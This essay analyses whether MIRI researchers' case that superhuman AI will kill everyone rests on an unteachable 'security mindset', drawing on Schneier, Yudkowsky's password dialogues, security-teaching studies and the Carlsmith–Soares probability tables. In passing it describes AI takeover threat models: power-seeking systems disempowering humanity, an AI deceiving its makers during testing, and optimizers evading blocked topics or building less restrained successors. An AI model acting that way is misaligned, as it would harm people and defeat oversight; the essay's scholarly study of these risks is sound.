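# Tacit understanding and security mindset as a defence of AI risk views that are not broken into premises

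## What the defence claims and the terms it uses

Some researchers think that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI more capable than any human, it will almost certainly kill everyone. The best known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Critics have repeatedly asked for their case as a short list of premises, so that readers could put a probability on each one. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues have published several lists, but they resist the idea that a list shows why they hold their views. One defence of this resistance is that the case rests on a skill, and that nobody learns a skill by reading a list. The skill is roughly the ability to see how a strong search for results will defeat a plan that looks safe.

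Yudkowsky set up the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI. MIRI's *Our Team* describes him as a decision theorist and Soares as the main author of most of its early mathematical research agenda. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares left a job as an engineer at Google to join in 2014 and is now the institute's president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A *pessimist*, in this dispute, is someone who accepts that title as more or less literally true of AI built with anything like present methods. Many people who worry about AI are not pessimists in this sense. A pessimist does not have to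 think the outcome is inevitable. Soares told an interviewer that he does not, because people could still decide not to build such AI.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The pessimists set a low standard for success. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, distinguishes giving an AI all of humanity's core values from giving it just enough of them that it does ambitious work without destroying the world. Bensinger thinks the first is close to impossible at the first attempt, and expects developers to fail at the second too unless somebody makes a breakthrough.

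Two further ideas appear in nearly every version of the case. The first, *orthogonality*, is the thesis that ability and goals can vary independently, so an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any end. If that is right, making a system smarter does not by itself improve its goals.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in *Superintelligence*. Bensinger notes that the pessimist needs a stronger version, in which most goals would give an agent reason to kill all humans if it had an easy and reliable way to do so.

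### Why critics ask for premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the AI doom argument, preferably with premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky replied with pointers to lists of considerations. Chalmers said he saw many relevant considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning". In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) thought the two had partly talked past each other, and tried to supply the kind of argument Chalmers had asked for.

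Erhardt's attempt is a fair example of *decomposition*, the splitting of a case into separate premises that a reader can judge one at a time. It has sixteen numbered statements. The core argument is that most possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much an agent wants them) are hostile to human values, and that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by many small corrections, is an unreliable way of choosing one, so we will most likely end up with a hostile one. Erhardt supports the claim about gradient descent by analogy with natural selection, which worked on reproductive success but produced creatures who want various other things. A reader who finds the analogy poor can see which premise to reject and how much of the argument depends on it. Erhardt claims only that the format is short and makes people see how their ideas fit together, and admits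 that some of the inferences are not deductively valid.

Both people who share the pessimists' alarm and people who oppose them want explicit premises. In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He builds his argument on four premises because earlier warnings "typically came without systematic arguments in support". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the pessimists, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they have no standard argument to answer and that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises". They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains no theory anyone could test against data. That is a separate complaint, since clearly listed premises may be untestable, and a view can yield sharp predictions without such a list.

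The demand to see the argument has some force because of what the pessimists want outsiders to accept. Soares told the same interviewer that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if their operators were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding.

As a complaint about MIRI in general, though, the charge that nobody there will state premises is wrong. Bensinger answered Chalmers with five. They concern AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can, and the first three hold "as a strong default", barring breakthroughs:

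1. Such systems, if they understand their situation and do not value human survival as an end, will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. They will not value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will soon scale them up to the point where they understand their situation and could do it.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then, given the other premises, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
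5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Two years later, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, again organised the case under five headings. But Bensinger would not grant Chalmers that the belief rested on the premises. According to the 2023 post, the actual reason people expect ruin is a shift in probability produced by many lines of evidence, not "a crisp deductive argument". Those lines of evidence carry different weight with different people and are hard to draw out accurately.

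A view held in this way is an *undecomposed view*, meaning that its holder has one connected picture and denies that separate premises represent it well. In a podcast that Gioino relays to readers, Soares compared his confidence to that of someone about to play chess against Magnus Carlsen, who is sure of the result but much less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. Anyone who tried to calculate the probability of losing by predicting Carlsen's moves one by one would get an absurdly small number. The comparison shows that confidence in an outcome need not come from confidence in the steps, but it doesn't show where that confidence should come from. In Carlsen's case it comes from a long public record of games, and no superintelligence has such a record.

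Pessimists dislike decomposition for more than one reason. Bensinger dislikes it because the evidence is plentiful and scattered. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities, and says that he has never reasoned this way. Unlike the defence from tacit understanding, neither reason requires any special skill in the person who holds the view. Scattered evidence can go into a long document, and one can show anybody a mistake in multiplying.

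### The defence in four steps

It runs as follows.

1. The case depends on a skill of noticing how optimization defeats plans.
2. People do not acquire this skill by reading statements.
3. A list of premises therefore leaves out what carries the conviction.
4. So a reader's failure to be moved by the list is weak evidence against the case.

This is a reconstruction, and the pessimists' own remarks fit some of the steps better than others. The first step has good support. Bensinger quotes an earlier piece in which Soares gives the main reason for thinking alignment is difficult: "this has been my experience from actually working on these problems". Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site where Yudkowsky did much of his writing, likens the skill to the habit Bruce Schneier described in computer security of thinking about how things can be made to fail. Security engineers face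 intelligent opponents who look for any flaw. Designers of a very capable AI face *adversarial optimization*, a search for results that is strong enough to find and use a flaw whether or not anyone means harm.

Bensinger's replies to two proposals give some idea of the skill. The first proposal is to train an AI to stop thinking whenever its thoughts approach a dangerous topic. Bensinger objects that in any rich field the dangerous topics are tangled up with the useful ones, that nobody knows how to specify which are which, and that a system searching hard for a solution will tend to find a route just outside whatever the developers blocked, so the rule will either cripple the system or fail to contain it. The second proposal is to build an AI that does not try very hard at anything. Bensinger replies that it may be convenient for a mild optimizer to build, or turn itself into, one that is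 not mild.

The second step concerns the difference between knowing the two replies and having the skill. A reader can memorise both replies and still have nothing to say about a third proposal, whereas someone with the skill is supposed to be able to go on to new cases unprompted.

The third step follows if the second is true. Bensinger's premises show where the loss would occur, because they depend almost entirely on the words "strong default". To a person who has watched dozens of proposals fail in similar ways, the phrase may mean something close to certainty. A newcomer reading the same list has to supply a number, perhaps 60 per cent, perhaps 90.

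The fourth step is a claim about evidence, which some invented figures can make precise. Suppose that 80 per cent of readers without the skill would find the list unconvincing if the case were sound, and 90 per cent if it were unsound. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one such reader unconvinced should lower the probability that the case is sound from 50 per cent to about 47. Now suppose that the list conveyed the full strength of the case, so that only 30 per cent would be unconvinced if the case were sound, and still 90 per cent if it were unsound. The same reaction should then lower the probability to 25 per cent. The step is therefore valid but limited. It applies only to readers who lack the skill, so it gives no ground for discounting somebody who has it and disagrees. It also removes a reason for doubt without supplying any reason for belief, since a person with a worthless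 theory could recite the same four steps.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea that people have knowledge they cannot put into words is respectable and much older than this dispute. It is usually traced to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the everyday example of a person who knows perfectly well how to ride a bicycle but cannot tell how he keeps his balance.

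Polanyi explained this by saying that people can describe what they are attending to, but often not what they rely on in order to attend to it. A cyclist watching the road relies on many small sensations of tilt and pressure without noticing each one. If he turns his whole attention to one of them, it loses the meaning it had as part of the ride, and he may well wobble. Polanyi held more generally that focusing wholly on a particular destroys its meaning. This idea appeals to a pessimist whose view is not broken into premises, because it describes how taking premises one at a time could lose something that was present in the whole.

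Polanyi's example of cycling supports the defence less than it first seems to. Cyclists cannot state what they know, yet most children learn to ride by practising, so knowledge that is tacit in Polanyi's sense can still be taught. A bystander who knows nothing about balance can also see whether the rider stays up. The example shows that people may have a skill they cannot explain, but they still have to show in some other way that they have it.

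### How strong the second step is

The claim that people do not acquire the skill by reading can mean several things, and the defence changes with the meaning. It may mean that the skill is *hard to convey*, so that a good list with many worked examples teaches part of it to some readers. It may mean that the skill is *not conveyable by a list*, though exercises or long work beside someone who has it might teach it. Or it may mean that the skill is *not conveyable at all*.

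If a list can convey the skill, but only with difficulty, then a careful reader who is unpersuaded by a careful list is still some evidence against the case, and the pessimists should write a better list. If no list can convey it but training can, that reader's reaction counts for little, but the reactions of people who have done the training should count for a good deal, and somebody could find out what they are. If nothing can convey it, no reaction from anyone without the skill is evidence against the case. Critics have most reason to distrust this last version, which also has the least support in what the pessimists have written.

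The nearest thing to a claim that this understanding cannot be taught comes from the 2021 discussions between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted parts of the argument. In the published exchange, Yudkowsky said that "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed". But earlier in the same conversation he had told Ngo that to grasp utility as he did "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He had then suggested one, which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility, work out how to drain it of money, and do this a few dozen times. This implies he thought exercises might work. In his 2022 list, he likewise wrote that he did not know how to train the ability into other people, but he did not say that no method exists.

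These remarks clearly support *hard to convey* and give some support to *not conveyable by a list*. None of them goes as far as *not conveyable at all*, and the pessimists do not act as if they believed it. For example, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). They must expect reading it to have some effect, though that effect may be to persuade readers rather than to teach them the skill.

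### What special pleading would be

Critics can reply that the defence is *special pleading*, which means exempting one's own case from a standard that one applies to others when no relevant difference justifies the exemption. The standard here is the common one that people who want others to act on an alarming conclusion should give reasons that the others can check.

The charge of special pleading is true only if the pessimists claim an exemption that they refuse to their opponents and nothing about their position justifies it. Imagine an engineer who has trained many language models and has a strong feeling, which she cannot put into words, that such systems are easy to control. A pessimist who dismisses her feeling because she has no argument, but asks for credit for a wordless skill of his own, is pleading specially unless he can point to a relevant difference between them. He might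 have a record of *advance predictions*, made before anyone knew the result, that were right where hers were wrong. He might have found flaws in particular plans that their proposers had missed but later confirmed. Or people who set out to learn the skill, including some who began as sceptics, might come to see the same flaws without prompting.

The charge would also fail if the pessimist claimed no exemption and let the published premises be judged by the ordinary standard. It would fail too if he gave the engineer's feeling the same weight as his own, though that would weaken his case. Their unspoken skills would then support opposite conclusions, and an outsider could choose between them only by looking at what each had got right.

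## Computer security, where the idea of a security mindset comes from

The skill that the pessimists claim to have is modelled on one from computer security, where people have long disagreed about whether it can be taught. The best-known account is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), which appeared in *Wired* and, under the title *The Security Mindset*, on his blog. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier first heard of it, he thought it would be a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. He did not think the security mindset came naturally to most people,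 including engineers.

Schneier had often wondered how much of the mindset was innate, and he guessed that domain expertise, such as cryptography or safecracking, was "far easier to teach". But he was introducing an undergraduate course that tried to teach the mindset, given by Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington. Kohno's students wrote security reviews of everyday things for a blog, such as traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and smart pill boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and she worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier thought one could quibble with her analysis, but he put that down to domain expertise and cared more that she had noticed the problem. He ended by saying that there was nothing magical about the class, and that anyone could exercise the mindset by trying to see the world as an attacker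 would.

The blog post is weak evidence that the class worked, since the student may have had the habit before she enrolled. But it does show what Schneier meant by difficulty. He thought the mindset was harder to teach than cryptography, but he still thought it was worth assigning as homework.

### Ordinary paranoia and the password file

In 2017 Yudkowsky took up Schneier's idea in two fictional dialogues for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, questions Coral, a security professional whose views are close to Yudkowsky's.

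Amber asks why security should be any different from ordinary debugging, and Coral replies with a calculation. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would try about 10^27 of them and have about a 1 in 10^2273 chance of hitting a bad one. Somebody who understands the program and looks for a bad input may find one quickly. Such a search is adversarial optimization, and Coral adds that it does not require malice. That is why Yudkowsky thinks the lesson carries over to AI, although some critics deny that training an AI is anything like a security problem.

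The main example in the dialogue is a computer that checks passwords. The simplest design keeps usernames and passwords in a file in a protected part of the disk, and it is safe only as long as nobody manages to read that file.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it whenever somebody logs in, so it must also store the key, and an attacker who can read the disk can look for the key too. Amber answers that the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why she does not use seven keys hidden in seven places, and Amber admits that this sounds silly but cannot say why. It is silly because the thefts are not independent. If each key had a separate one-in-ten chance of being stolen, an attacker would get all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a single bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes all seven, so if there is a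 one-in-ten chance that such a bug exists, seven keys are hardly safer than one. The extra code that hides the keys may even contain the bug.

Coral's design stores a *one-way hash* of the password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes and can't log in by typing one, because the computer will hash it again and find no match.

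Amber imagined an attack and tried to block it, which Yudkowsky calls *ordinary paranoia*. Coral instead removed the assumption that nobody can read the file. She would still protect the file, in case somebody breaks the hash function. She would also *salt* the hashes, adding a different random string to each password before hashing it, so that a thief cannot attack every account with one table of precomputed guesses. None of this helps a user whose password is "password", and a malicious program might still read a password from memory just after the user types it. So the design still depends on assumptions, but no longer on one that an attacker would have tried hard to break.

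The same habit applies to a real case in which the designers saw no threat. Companies used to send automatic emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements. An ordinary paranoid would ask how likely it was that anyone would register the domain, while Coral would design the system so that she did not need to know. In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that AI developers should likewise not have to guess how fast a system might improve itself overnight, because they should have built one that stops and waits for approval after any improvement beyond a set amount.

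Amber suspects that Coral's ideas differ from hers only in being cleverer. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy, but she thinks the two kinds of idea come from different kinds of thinking. Whoever is right, a reader can learn about hashing from the dialogue in five minutes and see why it is better than seven keys. The reader may still be unable to think of the equivalent of hashing for a system that nobody has built before.

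### Why Coral expects advice to fail

In the second dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, is not worried that people will trick the drones into handing over money, because he thinks nobody will program them to do that. Amber hopes Coral can give him a few tips. She says that even raising the project's chance of being secure from zero to 10 per cent would be worth a lot.

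Coral replies that help of this kind multiplies the odds and does not add percentage points. If *o* is the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, then the probability of success is

p = o / (1 + o)

and a graph of p against the logarithm of o is an S-shaped *logistic curve*, nearly flat at both ends. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that improved them fivefold would bring them to 200,000 to 1, and his chance would rise from 0.0001 per cent to 0.0005 per cent, which is 0.0 per cent both times after rounding. It would take almost nine such improvements to give him an even chance. The same fivefold improvement would take a project that started at 15 per cent to about 47 per cent, and Coral agrees that a project in that position is worth helping.

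The curve is only arithmetic, and the pessimistic conclusion depends entirely on the starting odds, which Yudkowsky chose for a character he had invented to be hopeless. Someone who thinks a real AI project starts with a 15 per cent chance of success can accept the whole calculation and conclude that advisers are well worth hiring.

Coral has other reasons to think that hiring a security adviser will not rescue the company. An adviser imposed by the investors will have to win an argument every time she wants something inconvenient, and she will soon use up her goodwill. She also cannot add security at the end, because every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust, along with every part that those parts interact with. Coral expects this to lengthen a novel project by at least two years or 50%, whichever is less, and Mr Topaz is afraid of being beaten to market. Coral would want three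 experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

Coral also borrows an argument about choosing an adviser from Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor. Graham observed that people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack that taste, so they end up hiring somebody who only looks like a good designer. Coral fears that people without a security mindset will choose security advisers in the same way.

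This last argument is awkward for the defence from tacit understanding, because if people without the skill cannot tell who has it, they cannot tell whether Coral has it. Amber asks how Coral knows that she is one of these rare people and is not overrating herself. Coral warns anxious readers not to underrate themselves, but never answers the question. Later she proposes finding a project leader whom Schneier would vouch for, which raises the question of why anyone should trust Schneier's judgement. In computer security, a working attack is a good way to answer such doubts. For example, a bank that is unsure about the expert it has hired can watch him log in as the chairman.

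### Whether the skill is rare

Coral's main evidence that the skill is rare and hard to pass on is the state of the internet. If a handful of platitudes could turn people into good security designers, she argues, the internet would look very different. She points to websites that require passwords to have capital letters, digits and punctuation, and so accept "Password1!" but reject a long string of random words, which is far harder to guess. She concludes that nobody at those companies both knew enough to see the mistake and had the standing to get it fixed.

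A reader who had recently taken a university class in computer security gave a more mundane explanation in a comment on the dialogue. Checking a password for punctuation is much easier than measuring how guessable it is, and companies reward programmers for finishing features. The reader had worked at a firm that was attacked because one engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe version. Searching the code for the standard function would have exposed the mistake and required no rare talent, but nobody had done it, even though the firm had a security team. Insecure software is therefore weak evidence about people's ability to learn security, since most of them have had little reason to learn it.

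Confusing tools are another cause. *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 analysis in which 88 per cent of 11,748 Android apps misused a cryptographic library at least once. Another study found that programmers wrote insecure code even when they had the official documentation, which fits Coral's doubts about instruction by reading. But Tahaei and colleagues recommend accessible training and libraries that are easier to use correctly, and neither depends on finding gifted people.

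The commenter also reported that the exam scores in the security class had a single peak, whereas one might expect two if people either have security ability or lack it. The single peak is weak evidence against such a divide. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores of the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and a talented 3 per cent of the class would hardly show up at all. An exam may also test knowledge of familiar flaws more than the ability to find new ones. Still, Yudkowsky is the one asserting a qualitative divide, and he offers no scores. His best authority for it is Schneier's remark about how hard the mindset is to teach, and he stops quoting Schneier's essay just before the sentences about Kohno's class.

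Arne Padmos, in *Against Mindset* (2018), questioned whether there is a single security mindset that could be rare. He found little evidence that one attitude lets people think like an attacker, and instead proposed several attitudes, each tied to particular roles in developing a system. Later interviews gave him some support. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, spoke to 21 cybersecurity professionals and distinguished three aspects of the mindset: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much the flaws matter in a wider context. These develop in different ways, so some may be easier to teach than others. All 21 people already identified strongly as having the mindset, so the interviews cannot show how common it is or whether it makes anyone better at the job. None of the three aspects is obviously the removal of assumptions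 from a design, which Yudkowsky considers the deepest part of the mindset.

Among people who have not selected themselves in this way, the mindset seems to vary a great deal. Tahaei and colleagues interviewed twenty computer science students in 2018, half of whom had taken a security course. They asked each student to plan an app for class discussions and then to say who might attack it and why. Two students could not list any words they associated with computer security. At the other extreme, a doctoral student in cryptography explained that people in his field assume the attacker could be any program. Several students changed their minds during the interview, apparently because nobody had asked them such questions before. This spread is hard to reconcile with a sharp line between people who have the ability and people who do not, though twenty interviews could not rule one out. *Understanding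 phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange*, a study of programmers' forums, concludes that developers there already question assumptions and think adversarially. But people who discuss phishing online are presumably more alert to attacks than most.

### Attempts to teach it

Coral is less gloomy about teaching the mindset in general than she is about Mr Topaz. She calls it "not entirely effable" and thinks some people may never manage it, but she says that talent benefits greatly from training and practice. She knows of exercises that teach ordinary paranoia reasonably well. For example, one professor set an exam that required the first hundred digits of pi, so students had to find a way to cheat to pass.

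She has one suggestion for the deeper skill, which she admits is a guess. The student writes down why a system is supposed to be safe, using only neutral statements of fact, and asks herself whether she really believes each one. "Nobody can guess the password" fails because it only expresses a hope. It is better to say that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so guessing it is as hard as guessing a random choice among about 10^15 possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries must also be justified. Perhaps the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and there are never more than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Together these allow just under 800 billion tries, which gives the attacker less than one chance in a thousand.

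Coral recommends breaking the claim that a system is safe into separate premises. There may be a good reason to demand this of a claim of safety and not of a prediction of failure, since a single false assumption can make a design unsafe, and someone can predict that it will fail without knowing which assumption is false. Still, the security mindset is evidently compatible with writing out separate statements, and Yudkowsky mentions that he was trying to write similar ones about aligning AI.

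It is hard to say how well any such training works, because for a long time teachers had no agreed way to measure the result. One group of researchers began building a test of adversarial thinking by polling experts to choose five core topics. *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (2017) describes how they then wrote scenarios based on those topics and asked 26 students at three American institutions, who had each completed at least one security course, to reason aloud about them. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) reports that six years into the project the group had two tests, was still validating them, and planned to compare teaching methods afterwards.

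Most evidence about teaching therefore comes from what students say about themselves. For example, Švábenský and Cermak (2018), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, had undergraduates learn network attack and defence by building games for other students to play. Over three semesters, the students reported gaining a deep understanding of the subject, and the players rated the games very highly. These results are encouraging for the course, but they don't show that anyone became better at finding flaws.

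*Think First, Verify Always* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people who had learned a set of principles for dealing with AI-enabled threats scored 65.3 per cent on a quiz, against 57.4 per cent for a control group. The reported statistics imply about 150 participants. The gap is roughly half a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen trained person would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 64 times in 100. The written principles modestly improved people's judgement in everyday scenarios, but the quiz did not involve designing a secure system.

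Feedback and direct experience also seem to help. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), students received reports on the security of code they had produced with AI tools. Among the 21 whose answers the researchers could match before and after, the number who gave no specific security reason for trusting or distrusting such code fell from eight to three. The follow-up survey was optional, so the more interested students may have been more likely to answer it. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), users of AI agents faced simulated attacks. In two of the study's groups, the worries of those who noticed an attack became more specific, and over 90 per cent of them said they would be more careful in future, though such promises are an unreliable guide to behaviour.

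*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports the result closest to the ability at issue, which is extending a skill to a new kind of case. Students who were used to reviewing ordinary software had to judge whether add-ons for AI agents were safe to install. They began overconfident. After a class activity, six of them were more specific about what to check, and their teachers concluded that the students had only needed to apply their existing habits of inspection to a new task. The sample is small. A teacher also had to point the students to the new task, and Coral thinks that people who look for flaws only when prompted lack even ordinary paranoia.

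### What became rules and what still takes practice

Much of what once required insight is now routine. Any programmer can look up how to hash and salt a password. The university course in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) follows a published security standard and has students diagram possible attacks, write "abuse cases" that describe how a system behaves under attack, and play a game called Protection Poker to compare risks. Teachers can also grade some of this work. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) used a rubric to score students' analyses from 0 to 3, partly on their use of STRIDE, a standard checklist of six types of threat.

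Coral accepts that such rules have value. She thinks a smart ordinary paranoid could protect a very simple system passably by looking up the usual protections and relying on software that professionals have checked. She is pessimistic about systems so new that no best practices exist. Someone designing such a system has to see which assumption will fail and find a design that does without it. None of the teaching studies tested whether students could do that, so they leave open whether a course could teach it. Computer security therefore gives good support to the view that the skill is hard to convey, and some support to the view that a list cannot convey the deeper part of it. It gives no support to the view that nobody can convey the skill at all, since the field keeps producing new experts.

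Security experts learn largely by attacking real systems to see which attacks work, and by watching other people break systems they thought were safe. Coral advises anyone building something wholly new to work out what they will do after the first try fails. The pessimists believe there will be no second try with superhuman AI. If so, nobody can have learned to foresee its failures by watching it fail, and whatever skill the pessimists have at foreseeing them must come from practice on something else.

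## Carlsmith's premises and Soares's objection to multiplying them

Coral asked anyone who calls a system safe to write down the reasons as separate statements. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did much the same for the claim that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigns a probability to each of six premises, and the probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares thought this figure far too low and blamed the method for part of the difference.

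Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their model of the world is accurate enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them *APS systems* (for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness), and he worries that some of them will seek power in ways nobody intended. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

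Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which he published with Carlsmith's answers inserted. He called the report clear and well reasoned and gave his own quick estimates for the same six premises. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 85% |
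| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 100% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 95% |
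| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. He gave the third only 40 per cent because, although he expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power improperly, a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it will actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system was deceiving its makers. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of all of humanity permanently losing power.

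Carlsmith told readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises.

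Carlsmith also anticipated the objection that a long list of premises lowers the final probability. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 per cent), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35 per cent), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent). The product is again about 5 per cent. This is a poor test of whether the longer list biased him, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions. He said he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

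### Soares's reply

On the three-premise version, Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that people have more time than he expected. But timing explains little of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, since assuming the first premise raises Carlsmith's to 7 per cent and Soares's to 90.

Soares's view did not require alignment to be uniquely difficult, only too difficult to solve in the time between the first team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He also expected few useful warnings, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He expected governments to waste any warning that did come, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of the coronavirus pandemic. A view of planning, related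 to what Yudkowsky calls *consequentialism*, underlay his position. On this view, any AI that can design working machinery is already steering towards outcomes.

Carlsmith disagreed with Soares about the warnings. He expected researchers to have years of work with systems capable enough to teach them about the real problem, and he pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he found the comparison with pandemic research fairly compelling, and he was already considering raising his probability for the fifth premise.

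Soares then turned to the method. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give each stage of an argument a probability somewhere around one half. With *n* stages the answer then comes out near

(1/2)ⁿ

which is 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two and close to their geometric mean, 4.4 per cent. Soares feared that the number of stages had largely determined the answer.

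The closeness to 4.4 per cent is probably a coincidence, and the six premises need not produce a low number. Soares got 69 per cent from them, and another reviewer of the report got about 30 per cent. His objection must therefore be that people are reluctant to assign 95 per cent to a claim about the future even when they should. He suspected himself of the same reluctance, because his answer had fallen from 77 to 69 per cent when he went from three stages to six. Some of that fall may be legitimate, because the longer list adds conditions that are not necessary for a catastrophe.

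The shared list did let Carlsmith and Soares see where they disagreed. If Carlsmith had used Soares's numbers for the third and fifth premises and kept his own for the other four, his estimate would have risen from 5 to 27 per cent. Much of their dispute is therefore about how hard it is to build a safe system that people would choose over a dangerous one, and whether a large disaster would grow into a total one.

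### Nate Silver and the six stages

Soares had in mind the *multiple-stage fallacy*, an error Yudkowsky had warned against years before. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each.

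By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that Silver had set the probabilities for the later stages too low. A candidate who has passed four stages he was expected to fail is probably much stronger than anyone thought, and a forecaster has to allow for that when estimating the later stages in advance. Yudkowsky did not say that 2 per cent had been unreasonable in August, when many people would have agreed with it.

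Most people find this hard to do. They may also forget that an outcome can come about in more than one way. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth unnecessary. And a sceptic who wants a low probability can always add another stage. Yudkowsky concluded that the method was doomed and nobody should use it.

### When multiplying misleads

An artificial example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an outcome requires three stages that all depend on one hidden factor, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Each stage has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the factor is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. The stages are otherwise independent.

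Somebody who considers any one stage alone should say 50 per cent, the average of 90 and 10. Multiplying three of these gives 12.5 per cent. But the right answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365

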